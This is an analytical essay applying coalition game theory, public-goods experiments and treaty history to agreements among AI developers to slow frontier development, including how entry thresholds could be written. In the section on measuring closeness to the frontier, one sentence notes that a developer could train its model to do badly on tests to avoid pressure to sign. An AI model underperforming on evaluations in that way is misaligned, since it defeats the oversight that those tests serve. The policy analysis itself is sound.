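Most climate models assume that a country's cost of cutting emissions does not depend on what other countries do. An AI developer that slows down may also lose customers and staff to developers that do not. Suppose each signatory suffers a fixed loss of this kind, on top of the cost of restraint itself. In a coalition of three, each signatory would otherwise be exactly indifferent to leaving, so any such loss, however small, breaks up the coalition. In a coalition of two, each signatory gets 10 before this loss and would get 9.5 without the agreement, so the coalition breaks up if the loss exceeds 0.5, about 5 percent of what a developer gets with no agreement.

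The result is different if the loss depends on how much a developer restrains. Suppose a developer loses 0.5b for every unit by which its restraint exceeds the average of the other nine, and gains as much for every unit below that average. Signatories can then limit the loss by restraining less. A coalition of three is still stable, though only barely. Its members restrain by about 2.6 units each instead of 3, and outsiders by 0.5 instead of 1, so total restraint falls from 16 units to about 11.

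Rivalry with outsiders can break a coalition or only weaken it, depending on whether signatories can adjust their terms. A halt leaves them no way to adjust, so their loss is closer to fixed. If signatories can relax their terms when outsiders get closer, as some of the labs' safety frameworks allow, they are more likely to stay together but will achieve less.

Rivalry also affects whether an agreement helps or harms the developers outside it. Finus and Pintassilgo note that cooperation is usually difficult to sustain when a growing coalition benefits outsiders and easy when it harms them, because they then want to join. A pact to slow down benefits outsiders by making the world safer and leaving them more customers. A pact whose members shared safety methods, chips or market access only with one another might harm outsiders enough to outweigh these benefits.

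### Few developers and unequal ones

The number of developers does not affect how many will sign in the ten-developer example, but it greatly affects how much three signatories can achieve:

| Developers | Signatories in the largest stable coalition | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 3 | 45% |
| 10 | 3 | 12% |
| 20 | 3 | 3% |

If only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mattered, they could make a complete agreement among themselves. They could not if each of the dozens of capable Chinese developers counted as a separate player. If the American and Chinese governments could each bind their own companies, there would be only two players, and an agreement between them would cover everyone. In theory, this favors negotiating between governments instead of between labs, though it assumes that governments can bind their companies.

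Developers also differ in size and in what they stand to lose. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010) reports that stable coalitions of identical nations have at most three members, but that later research by Barrett and McGinty found larger and more useful coalitions among nations with different costs and benefits. Grabisch and colleagues describe a less encouraging result by Pavlova and de Zeeuw, in which large coalitions are stable only if they include countries that profit a lot from emitting and suffer little from pollution, and these countries contribute little. An AI agreement could likewise grow by adding firms that hardly slow down.

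Payments between members can make inequality useful. Suppose one developer gains 4b from each unit of restraint and another gains b. On their own, they restrain by four units and one. If they sign a pact and each restrain by five, the first is better off by 15.5 and the second is worse off by 7, so the second refuses. But if the first pays the second anything between 7 and 15.5, both gain. Finus and Pintassilgo find that differences between countries become an asset with such transfers. A government has a whole population to protect, so it gains more from restraint than a start-up does and would be a natural payer. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) write that members can finance the payments themselves, but that enlarging the coalition also requires some form of commitment.

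Uncertainty about who will benefit can also make coalitions larger. Finus and Pintassilgo describe a three-country model by Na and Shin in which all three countries sign if they do not yet know which of them will gain most from cutting emissions, but at most two sign once they know. AI developers might similarly find it easier to agree while none of them is sure of being ahead.

### Models of an AI race

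The ten-developer example adds up everyone's restraint and leaves out who finishes first. Models of an AI race instead start from a prize for the winner, and most of them give every developer the same choices, with no agreement to join or refuse.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early and influential one. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the less safety it chose, the likelier it is to cause a disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity, e, which is 0 if they do not mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success seems as bad to them as a disaster. If there are n teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is

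1 − μ/(en)

or zero if μ is at least as large as en. With μ and e both at 1, the chance is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Halving the enmity removes the danger for two teams and reduces it to 60 percent for five.

All the teams in this model are racing, so the model can represent a partial agreement only as a merger. If three of the five teams merged, three teams would remain, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80 percent to 67 percent. The race would still be dangerous because the merged team would be competing with the two outsiders.

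Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more. With two teams, making all capabilities public raises the chance of disaster from 50 percent to 67 percent. This result differs from Fudenberg and Koh's case for openness about internal capabilities because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot react, so a team that sees a close rival can only cut its own safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other, so each can hold back on condition that the other does. An agreement that lasts for months or years is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model.

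*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well race and hope to win.

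A danger that also threatens non-signatory developers will make them hold back only if they believe their own restraint would noticeably reduce it. A lab that is one of 20 in a race may reasonably think that the other 19 will determine the outcome.

Fudenberg and Koh get a more hopeful result partly because they have only two firms. If the two are level and one has stopped, the other knows that going on would create the danger. The levels of danger at which racing gives way to restraint depend on three quantities: g, the speed of safety research as a fraction of the top speed of development; α, how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability; and β, how fast it shrinks with its rival's. If the danger is constant once the leader passes what safety research can handle:

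- below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not;
- between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are possible;
- above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and an unconditional race is not.

Rivalry (β) appears only in the lower limit, and stronger rivalry reduces that limit. When each firm's progress hurts the other more, a race between equals is less profitable for both, so restraint becomes possible at a lower level of danger. Rivalry therefore gives competitors a reason to agree, although it also gives them a reason to cheat.

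Fudenberg and Koh also calculate what a leader loses by slowing down alone. In one example in the middle range, the leader holds back until its rival, which races throughout, catches up. The leader gains a short safe period but loses its lead, and its payoff is about 1.5 percent lower than if it had raced from the start. A firm that expects even this small loss would not slow down.

Both firms in the model estimate the danger the same way. A third lab that thought the risk was negligible would behave like a firm below the lower limit and race, whatever the other two did. Because the danger depends on the most capable AI system, that lab could cancel the entire benefit of their restraint once it passed them. In the ten-developer example, by contrast, restraint by three signatories always reduces the danger somewhat.

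Competition between states may be even less responsive to a shared danger. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) observes that the United States and China are accelerating investment in AGI while acknowledging that it could fail catastrophically. Ordinary investment theory predicts that they would wait when so much is uncertain. Tan instead models them as competitors who each want to move first, in a race where greater speed also affects how much damage a catastrophe would do.

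### What one lab's restraint achieves

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives illustrative numbers for the race between American labs. Three equal labs develop AI over the same range of capability as the leader in *Agreements Have a Clock*. If they race, each puts half its computing power into capability research and finishes in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6 percent.

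Gan traces the difference to how much each extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab accepts it. Under the common rule, 0.25 percent is enough, because the only cost of waiting is that profits come later. A lab that chooses for itself requires

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

A racing lab accepts another month of waiting only if it reduces the danger by about 8.3 percent, 33 times the 0.25 percent that the common rule requires. That 0.25 percent is the monthly cost of waiting (r). Free riding multiplies it by the number of labs (N), because each of three labs takes into account only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. This raises the required reduction to 0.75 percent. Rivalry adds another 7.5 percentage points in the calibration. Its effect depends on how much an early finish improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize (κ) and on the prize's share of the industry's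 total value (π).

These figures suggest that rivalry is a much bigger obstacle than the free riding that economists find in climate treaties. But Gan did not measure rivalry. The calibration assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research and sets κ to match. The result also depends on how dangerous the race is. If the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 25 percent instead of 75, a racing lab requires about seven times the reduction that the common rule does, and free riding accounts for more of the extra risk.

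More competitors also shorten the race and make catastrophe more likely. With two labs instead of three, the race takes almost 28 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four or five labs, it takes less than 15 months and the chance is 81 percent.

In this model, a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would not last. At the rule's slow pace, another month reduces the danger by only 0.25 percent, far less than a lab choosing for itself requires, so each lab would speed up again. If one lab kept to that pace alone, the other two would cut their research from 50 percent of their computing power to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction achieved if all three followed the rule.

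Other labs might not slow down at all. According to the Harris School of Public Policy article, competitors in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues slow down in response to a credible commitment. In Gan's model, the response to a small cut depends on how large the prize is compared with what each surviving lab is worth without it. With three labs, the others slow down if the prize is more than three times that amount and speed up if it is less. With four labs, the threshold is eight times. Other labs could therefore slow down in a winner-takes-all market (negative leakage) and speed up in a market with room for several successful labs (ordinary leakage).

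Gan applies the model to the White House Accord, which sets up audits but no speed limit, and concludes that it will not slow the race. Audits might still lead labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 54 percent. The labs would use some of the added safety to go faster, raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent. If the labs did the same safety work under a common rule, the chance would be about 4 percent.

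Complete openness is the only other thing that slows the labs to the coordinated pace. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, so none would have a reason to hurry for the prize. Each lab's research would also advance all the others' models, so each would take into account all the danger it added. Complete openness requires much more than releasing a model's weights, which need not reveal how the developer trained it. Delaying publication or keeping any research private would bring back part of the race. Gan's model also leaves out foreign competitors, who could read the published findings without publishing their own.

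## Minimum-participation clauses in theory, experiments and treaties

In the ten-developer example, a coalition larger than three breaks up because a developer that leaves can count on the rest to carry on. A minimum-participation clause removes that certainty, because the agreement binds nobody until a set number of parties, or parties that account for a set share of the activity, have joined. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, note that almost all international environmental treaties contain a minimum-participation clause.

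### Signing without the risk of acting alone

Suppose the ten developers agree that nothing takes effect until all ten have signed. Each gets 50 if all sign and 9.5 if anyone refuses, so a developer can't lose by signing, whatever it expects the others to do. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) describes such clauses as a remedy for uncertainty about whether other states are willing to cooperate. The clauses don't address cheating by signatories once the agreement is in force.

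A lower threshold gives developers less incentive to sign. If the threshold is seven and exactly seven developers sign, each gets 27.5, and none wants to withdraw, because everyone would then fall back to 9.5. But an eighth developer would get 34 by signing and 51.5 by staying out, so no more than seven will sign, and each of the ten would rather be one of the three outsiders. In the experiments in McEvoy's *Not It*, people were more likely to rush to opt out when the gain from free riding was larger.

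### Whether the others would really give up

The clause works only if developers believe the others will respect it. If the tenth developer refuses to sign, the other nine do better by dropping the clause and going ahead (41.5 each) than by respecting it (9.5). A tenth developer that foresees this expects 81.5 from refusing and 50 from signing. If it is unsure what the nine would do, refusing is still the better choice as long as it thinks they are more than 56 percent likely to go ahead.

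The nine might not all stay either. Developers that look several moves ahead would expect one more to leave and the other eight to stay. The first to refuse would then get 65.5, still more than 50. If everyone expects the others to renegotiate, the clause achieves no more than foresight would alone.

The threat is more believable when the clause is hard to remove. Governments that want to drop a clause from a treaty have to negotiate a new text and get it through their parliaments again, which can take years. Companies could change a contract among themselves much faster.

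The threat is also believable if the nine would be worse off going ahead. Suppose each would suffer a fixed loss from competing with an unrestrained tenth developer. They would give up the agreement if that loss exceeded 32, the difference between 41.5 and 9.5. The clause is therefore more credible when labs have more reason to fear outsiders, and so more need of it. It would be easy to believe for a year-long halt with a close rival outside, but hard to believe for audits, which burden labs so little.

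A drawback of a credible clause is that it lets the last signatory demand a larger payment. If the nine can go ahead alone, the tenth developer's signature is worth 76.5 to them in total. The tenth would want at least 31.5 to stop free-riding, so they would settle on a payment between 31.5 and 76.5. If the agreement fails without the tenth developer, the nine stand to lose 364.5. It could demand almost all of that, even though it would gain 40.5 by signing without payment.

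### How parties choose the threshold

In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) ask why countries that want to free ride would bind themselves with a minimum-participation clause. In their model, countries first set the threshold, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their policies. The threshold holds together a partial coalition. In the working-paper version, they use this result to explain why all the countries in a negotiation often accept such a clause even when some of them do not intend to sign.

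The ten-developer example shows why they might. An outsider gets 15.5 when three others sign and 51.5 when seven do. A developer that plans to stay out therefore wants a high threshold, as long as the others can reach it without that developer.

A developer that does not know whether it will be a signatory has a different reason to want a high threshold. The average payoff across all ten developers is 14.3 with three signatories, 34.7 with seven and 50 with ten. If each developer thinks it is as likely as any other to be a signatory, all of them should choose a threshold of ten. McEvoy and colleagues derive the same result for a simpler game, in which self-interested players vote for the threshold that is best for the group and then meet it.

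A minimum-participation clause can stop a party from free riding on an agreement that benefits it, but it can't persuade a party to sign an agreement that would leave it worse off. In the earlier example of two unequal developers, the one that gains less from restraint would lose by signing on equal terms, so it would need a payment to sign even if the clause required both signatures.

When parties differ greatly in size, the number of signatures is also a poor measure of whether enough of them have joined. Many small parties could meet a numerical threshold without reducing the problem much, and the few large parties that had signed would then be bound while their main rivals were not. Treaties therefore often require that the parties account for a minimum share of emissions or consumption, as well as setting a minimum number of parties.

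### Refusing a smaller agreement in the laboratory

*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2006) tested whether people willing to join an agreement will go ahead without those who are not. Groups of four played 20 rounds at the University of Amsterdam. In each round, every player received 20 points to keep or contribute to a common fund. Each point in the fund gave each of the four players 0.4 points in one version and 0.65 in the other. A player who cared only about money would contribute nothing, although all four would be better off if everyone contributed everything.

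Players could first volunteer for an organisation whose members had to contribute all their points. The volunteers learned how many of them there were and then voted on whether to set it up. A single no vote blocked it. Players who had not volunteered could contribute as many points as they liked.

With the lower return, each member of a three-member organisation earned about 23.3 points, and the outsider, who contributed nothing, earned 44. If nobody contributed, everyone kept 20. Three volunteers would therefore earn more by setting up the organisation, but they did so only 23 percent of the time. With the higher return, three members could earn 38.3 points each, but they set it up only 37 percent of the time. When all four volunteered, they set it up 69 percent of the time with the lower return and 91 percent with the higher one.

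Standard theory predicted organisations of three members with the lower return and two with the higher one. In theory, players should accept a profitable agreement even if someone else free rides on it. Real players often refused, which makes the threat behind a minimum-participation clause more believable than the theory suggests. But by refusing, they gave up the gains from an agreement. With the lower return, groups had no organisation in 57 percent of rounds.

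Groups got better at forming an organisation with practice. With the lower return, one or two of the 11 groups had an organisation at the beginning, and eight had one in rounds 18 and 19. With the higher return, all 11 had one in round 19, but only six did in the final round. Some of the cooperation therefore seems to have depended on expecting further rounds. Governments that meet every year also interact repeatedly, but developers who need one agreement before AI reaches a dangerous threshold might not get 20 attempts.

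McEvoy and colleagues let players choose the threshold before deciding whether to join, as treaty negotiators do. Their 72 subjects played in groups of six for 20 rounds. Everyone voted for a threshold between one and six, and the number with the most votes won. Players then decided one after another whether to join, and could see earlier decisions. Each player started with 10 tokens and gave them up if they had joined and an agreement formed. Each contribution was worth 4.5 tokens to all six players on average.

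In half of the sessions, every contribution was useful, so the best outcome was for all six players to join. Groups chose a threshold of six in 72 percent of these rounds and then met it 95 percent of the time. In the other half, contributions after the third were worthless, so the best outcome was for three players to join and three to free ride. Groups chose a threshold of three in about half of these rounds, but three-member agreements formed in only about half of the rounds when they did.

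| Experiment | Rounds with an agreement | Rounds in which everyone joined | Rounds with no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosfeld and colleagues, lower return | 43% | 36% | 57% |
| Kosfeld and colleagues, higher return | 60% | 41% | 40% |
| McEvoy and colleagues, six members best | 85% | 68% | 15% |
| McEvoy and colleagues, three members best | 47.5% | 18% | 52.5% |

The failures in the last row are striking because an agreement of three benefited its members. In the version where all players had the same payoffs, members earned 13.5 tokens each instead of 10, and outsiders earned 23.5. If all six joined, everyone earned 13.5, so expanding the agreement from three to six members helped no one and left each of the three who would otherwise have stayed out 10 tokens worse off. Even so, 27 percent of votes were for a threshold of six.

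McEvoy and colleagues explain this by aversion to inequality. In their model, a player subtracts from its payoff a fraction of the average amount by which the others are ahead. In a three-player agreement, three of the five players other than a given member are ahead of it by 10 tokens, so the average is six. The agreement is worth 3.5 tokens to that member, so a player that subtracts more than about 58 percent of the average gap will refuse to join, even though refusing leaves it with less money.

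In other sessions, half of each group received five tokens per contribution and the other half four. This inequality did not significantly affect how often agreements formed, but it was mild compared with the gap between a leading lab and a start-up.

Other experiments also favour requiring everyone to join. Wichardt's *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* reports that a unanimity rule is the most effective kind once established. McEvoy (2008) found that average contributions rose significantly when an agreement needed all the players. When members could break their promises and had to pay for enforcement themselves, contributions fell. In the experiments by Kosfeld's and McEvoy's teams in the table, the rules forced members to contribute, so those results reflect fear of outsiders but not distrust among signatories.

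### When joining becomes worthwhile by itself

A threshold stops free riding only until enough parties have joined. Some agreements have a stronger property called tipping, where everyone else wants to join once enough parties have.

In *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2015), groups of five students chose between two games. In the first, an ordinary free-rider problem, everyone would earn 10 tokens if all contributed, but a player who held back while the other four contributed would earn 13. In the second, a player who held back earned five tokens however much the others contributed, so contributing earned more than holding back once enough others contributed.

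When full cooperation paid 10 in both games, all 20 groups were playing the tipping game by the second of four votes. When it paid only eight in the tipping game, every group began with the ordinary game, and ten groups never left it. Contributions in the ordinary game fell from 62 percent in the first round to 5 percent in the last. The groups that switched to the tipping game were all contributing fully by the end of each set of rounds, so they did better in that game despite its lower maximum payoff.

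Another 20 groups had to play both games before voting. Five of them failed to cooperate in the tipping game and later voted for the ordinary game every time. Voting helped in the original version because players could see who intended to contribute.

Barrett and Dannenberg see the same reluctance in the history of oil pollution at sea. For more than 50 years, governments tried to limit the amount of oil that tankers discharged. Such limits were cheaper in theory but hard to monitor. In the 1970s governments turned to a tanker design standard, which cost more but was easy to check. As more ports accepted only tankers that met the standard, owners had more reason to adopt it.

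### Four entry rules

| Treaty | What it needed to enter into force | Adopted | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 11 ratifications, covering two-thirds of 1986 world consumption | September 1987 | January 1989 | 15½ months |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties, covering 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | December 1997 | February 2005 | 7 years 2 months |
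| Paris Agreement | 55 parties, covering 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions | December 2015 | November 2016 | 11 months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | ratification by 44 named states | September 1996 | not in force | over 30 years so far |

The Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its entry rule, in UNEP's *Article 16*, set a target date of 1 January 1989, to be postponed only if too few countries had ratified by then. Enough had, according to a note to the text published by Qanoon.om. The required two-thirds of consumption would have been hard to reach without the United States or most of the European Community, so both had some bargaining power, but neither delayed the treaty's entry into force to get better terms. The Community had already obtained one concession in the treaty itself, which lets its members meet their consumption limits jointly.

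The clause did little more than set the date the treaty took effect. The main reason for other countries to join was the treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members, which Barrett and Dannenberg credit with turning protection of the ozone layer into a tipping game. An entry threshold suits that kind of treaty, because countries do not have to accept limits until enough others have joined to make membership worthwhile.

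The Paris Agreement entered into force even faster. Article 21, which Lewik reproduces, counts the emissions of every country, not just industrialised ones. China and the United States, which together produced about 38 percent of the total, both joined in September 2016. A month later, the European Union and several of its members took the total past the 55 percent threshold. No country could block entry into force alone, because even without both China and the United States, the others produced about 62 percent of emissions.

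Joining also committed countries to little, since each wrote its own target and the agreement has no penalty for missing it. They therefore had little need for the clause's reassurance, but the clause also determined when the agreement entered into force, and this affected how soon a party could leave. A party could not give notice of withdrawal until three years after entry into force, and the notice took another year. The agreement entered into force four days before the 2016 American presidential election. Donald Trump, who won, wanted to leave but could not complete the withdrawal until November 2020.

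### Russia's price for Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol set emission limits for industrialised countries. Its rule for entering into force had two conditions, and the minimum number of parties was much easier to meet than the other. Iceland became the 55th party in May 2002, according to Akarinohon's *List of Kyoto Protocol signatories*. The United Nations treaty record shows that nearly all the countries that had ratified by then were developing states without emission limits. Only Romania, the Czech Republic and Iceland had accepted a limit.

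Weighting ratifications by emissions gave a few countries much more power than the rest. In the table of 1990 emissions published with UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol*, the United States accounts for 36.1 percent of the industrialised countries' total, Russia for 17.4 percent and Japan for 8.5 percent. The United States rejected the treaty in 2001, which left at most 63.9 percent available to meet the 55 percent threshold. Losing Russia as well would have reduced that to 46.5 percent, while losing Japan instead would have reduced it to 55.4 percent. The treaty therefore could not enter into force without Russia, and could do so without Japan only if Australia, with 2.1 percent, ratified. Australia did not ratify until 2007, so Japan's ratification in June 2002 was essential too.

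The drafters had given no single country a veto, since the threshold could be met without any one of them. Russia gained a veto only because the United States left. A threshold above 63.9 percent would have given the United States a veto instead. A threshold of 44 percent would have let the treaty begin without either country, because the countries that had ratified by late 2004, before Russia joined, accounted for 44.2 percent.

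Russia could ratify at very little cost. Its target was to keep emissions at their 1990 level, and they had fallen far below that when its economy collapsed. It could sell the unused part of its allowance to other countries, although the United States, which would probably have been the biggest buyer, had withdrawn. In April 2004, the Carnegie Endowment (2004) called Kyoto "a big, valuable card" that Russia could use to get better terms for joining the World Trade Organization (WTO).

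Russia had already used this leverage once, at a conference in Marrakesh in November 2001. UNFCCC's *Forest management activities under Article 3.4 of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001), a decision that applied only to Russia, raised the amount of carbon absorbed by managed forests that it could count towards its target from 17.63 million to 33 million tonnes a year. Russia already had plenty of unused allowance, and the decision gave it more.

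The European Union made the larger concession. It wanted the treaty to enter into force, and Russia needed its approval to join the WTO. The two sides had negotiated for six years, and the EU had insisted that Russia raise its low domestic energy prices to world levels. In May 2004, it dropped that demand and backed Russia's membership, according to AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004). European Sources Online adds that Russia got until 2007 to open its telecoms market and until 2013 to reform the fees it charged foreign airlines for flying over its territory.

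Vladimir Putin came close to saying publicly that Russia would ratify Kyoto in return for EU support on WTO entry. DW's *EU Backs Russian Entry to WTO* reports him saying that the EU "has met us halfway" on trade, that this was bound to help Russia's position on Kyoto, and that Russia would speed up ratification. Lawrence Journal-World's *EU backs Russia’s WTO bid* reports that he also denied any link between the two. The EU might have relaxed its terms anyway, since the talks had lasted six years and it had its own reasons for wanting Russia in the WTO. But Bellona calls the May deal the breakthrough, noting that Putin had endorsed Kyoto several times over the years without allowing a vote in parliament. His economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, led a final, unsuccessful campaign against the treaty.

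Russia ratified on 18 November 2004, and the treaty entered into force 90 days later. The EU had made concessions for an agreement that benefited every party. In return, Russia had sought WTO membership, but it did not join until 2012 because other members still had to approve its application.

It is hard to know whether Russia would have ratified for less. Cope and Morrow, in *The Limits of Information Revelation in Multilateral Negotiations*, show that negotiators cannot always tell which states need a concession and which would merely like one. A state gains nothing by revealing the least it would accept. Russia had spare allowances to sell and few cuts to make, so it may well have merely wanted more, but the EU would have taken a serious risk by testing that.

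The concession brought the treaty into force but did little to restrain emissions. Russia's limit was above its actual emissions, so ratifying did not require it to cut anything. The clause let the EU, Japan and Canada ratify without fear that the treaty would bind them alone, but it could not keep them in afterwards. Canada later withdrew, and Japan declined to take part in the second phase. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that the treaty had little if any effect on emissions overall.

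The clause did not stop the largest emitter from free riding either. Like the tenth developer in the example, the United States could leave knowing that the others might go ahead. Some governments reacted as the laboratory players had. Kosfeld and colleagues note that Australia's environment minister, Robert Hill, said in 2001 that he did not think Kyoto would succeed without the Americans. Most industrialised countries went ahead anyway, so the threat to give up a smaller agreement was weaker among governments than among the students in Amsterdam.

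### Forty-four vetoes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, has the strictest kind of participation threshold. It takes effect only if all 44 listed states ratify it. These states had taken part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia in particular wanted a rule that would bind India, Pakistan and Israel, which had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

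The rule gave those three states a veto, along with the other 41. India objected to being on the list and blocked the text in the negotiating conference, so supporters took it to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

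With nine states missing, none holds the deciding ratification, as Russia did in 2004. A concession that persuaded Egypt would still leave eight others to persuade, so there is little point in offering one. Several are also waiting for a rival to join first, as Pakistan is for India. Even without such rivalries, a long list of required ratifications is hard to complete. If each of 44 states had an independent 95 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be about 10 percent. At 99 percent each, it would be 64 percent.

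In the experiments, unanimity worked well among four or six people who would all gain from an agreement. The test-ban treaty required it of many more parties, some of which thought the treaty was against their interests. In those conditions, the clause protects each state from being bound alone, but it also makes it likely that no state will ever be bound. The delay also holds up on-site inspections, which cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

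It has had less effect on testing itself. The five recognised nuclear powers had all stopped their test explosions by the time the treaty opened for signature in 1996, and none waited for the other 43 states to ratify. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea began in 2006, but the five did not resume in response. Their long lead protected them. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and knew far more about its weapons than any newcomer could learn from a handful of tests.

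## How an entry threshold for AI developers could be written

The Kyoto Protocol's threshold was based on the number of parties and their emissions, and the test-ban treaty's was a list of 44 states. Drafters of an AI agreement would have to choose among less settled measures: the number of developers, their share of computing power, a list of named developers, or how close each developer is to the frontier.

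### What to count

Signatures are the easiest thing to count, but an agreement can have many of them without the developers who matter. If the Seoul commitments had required 16 companies to sign, they could have taken effect without DeepSeek. A company could also split in two and sign twice. To prevent this, a drafter could count only developers that have trained a model with more than a set amount of computation. But this rule would exclude capable newcomers, because matching a given model takes less computation every year.

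Share of computing power is the closest equivalent to share of emissions. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a slowdown agreed between the United States and China, includes a detailed scheme for counting it. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto 2026), companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s (a common Nvidia chip), worth about $100 million, declare their holdings first. Within a year, the count covers every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's computing power. About 1 percent of chip sales cannot be traced to a final location, mainly because chips are smuggled or discarded.

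In Plan A, however, this counting happens after the two governments have made a deal and admitted each other's inspectors. Negotiators setting an entry threshold would need the figures before anyone has agreed to inspections. They could use shares from a past year, as the Montreal and Kyoto treaties did, but those shares would soon be out of date. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, three-quarters of it at any time will be less than a year old.

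The same chips can train a model or serve customers, so a company could claim that chips used for a training run were serving customers. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that no technology for verifying how AI chips are used is mature yet, and that barely 50 people worldwide are working on it. Counting all of a company's chips would be easier than counting only those used for training, but it would give a lot of weight to companies that mostly rent theirs out.

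A list of developers is simple to apply but can quickly become outdated. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 proposal for a pledge by lab employees, suggests a list of seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Two months later, Moonshot, which is not on the list, released Kimi K3, a near-frontier model. Naming states instead of companies would avoid this problem if each government could bind its own developers, including future ones.

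The fourth option is to require every developer within, say, six months of the frontier to sign. This most directly measures what the signatories fear, but the measurements are poor. Estimates of Kimi K3's distance from the frontier ranged from zero to six months. A developer that wanted to avoid pressure to sign could keep its best model private or train it to do badly on tests, and one that wanted a veto could release its model early.

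A halt would also bring more developers within six months of the frontier. If outsiders gain a month on the signatories for every month of the halt, after a year the rule would cover every developer that was within 18 months of the frontier when the halt began. If all of them had to be members for the agreement to stay in force, it would probably collapse. A drafter could avoid this by fixing the list of covered developers on a single date before the halt begins.

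### Coverage and vetoes

Suppose developer A has 30 percent of computing power, B 25, C 20, D 10, E 8 and F 7. If an agreement takes effect at 75 percent, A, B and C can bring it into force by themselves. Only A can block it alone, because the other five have 70 percent between them. If B refuses to sign, the other five have exactly 75 percent, so all of them must sign. That would give C, D, E and F a veto each, much as the American withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol gave one to Russia.

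With a 91 percent threshold, A, B, C and D can each block the agreement. E and F cannot do so alone, because the other developers have 92 percent without E and 93 percent without F. E and F could block it together, and if they merged, the new company would have a veto. E could also gain a veto by increasing its share from 8 percent to just over 9. A threshold based on computing power can thus give a developer a reason to buy more chips, which would work against a slowdown.

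| Threshold | Fewest developers that can meet it | Developers that can each block it | Largest share that can stay outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | none | 50% |
| 70% | 3 | none | 30% |
| 75% | 3 | A | 25% |
| 81% | 4 | A, B, C | 19% |
| 91% | 5 | A, B, C, D | 9% |
| 100% | 6 | all six | none |

A developer can block the agreement if its share is larger than the threshold allows to stay outside. To prevent the agreement from starting without a developer that has a 10 percent share, a drafter therefore has to give a veto to every developer with at least that share. In this example, 70 percent is the highest threshold that gives nobody a veto, but it would let the agreement start without A, the largest developer.

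### A small developer close behind

Computing power is an imperfect guide to which non-signatories matter. Suppose that F is three months behind the frontier and D is 18 months behind. A threshold of 91 percent of computing power lets the agreement begin without F but not without D, which gives D a veto. D's absence would do less harm than F's, because if the signatories then stopped for a year, F would catch up after three months while D would still be behind at the end of the year.

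Something like F exists. Anthropic accepts that Chinese labs, though short of chips, have built models close in intelligence to American ones.

A drafter could deal with this by setting two conditions, as the Montreal and Kyoto treaties did. For example, an agreement could require signatures from developers with 70 percent of computing power and from every developer that is within six months of the frontier on a fixed date. If only A, B and F are that close to the frontier, each of them has a veto and no other developer does. At least one of the other three must also sign, since A, B and F have only 62 percent of computing power.

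This lets F demand large concessions for signing. But the signatories would get something they need in return, whereas under the 91 percent rule they might have to make concessions to D and get very little. For an agreement on audits, which takes signatories little time, they could drop the second condition and let F stay outside.

### How long restraint lasts

If a close rival refuses to join, signatories can still limit how long they hold back by including a sunset clause, which ends restraint on a fixed date unless they renew it. They would want that date to come before the outsider catches up, but the timing may be hard to predict. Gan's catch-up times for a follower six months behind range from 4.4 to 12 months, so a cautious drafter would start with a term of about four months and allow renewals if tests showed the outsider catching up more slowly.

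An end date also affects what members do before it arrives. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke points out that developers who expected an agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing to speed up, for instance by stockpiling chips or designing their next training runs. Companies would also know when to lobby their governments against renewal.

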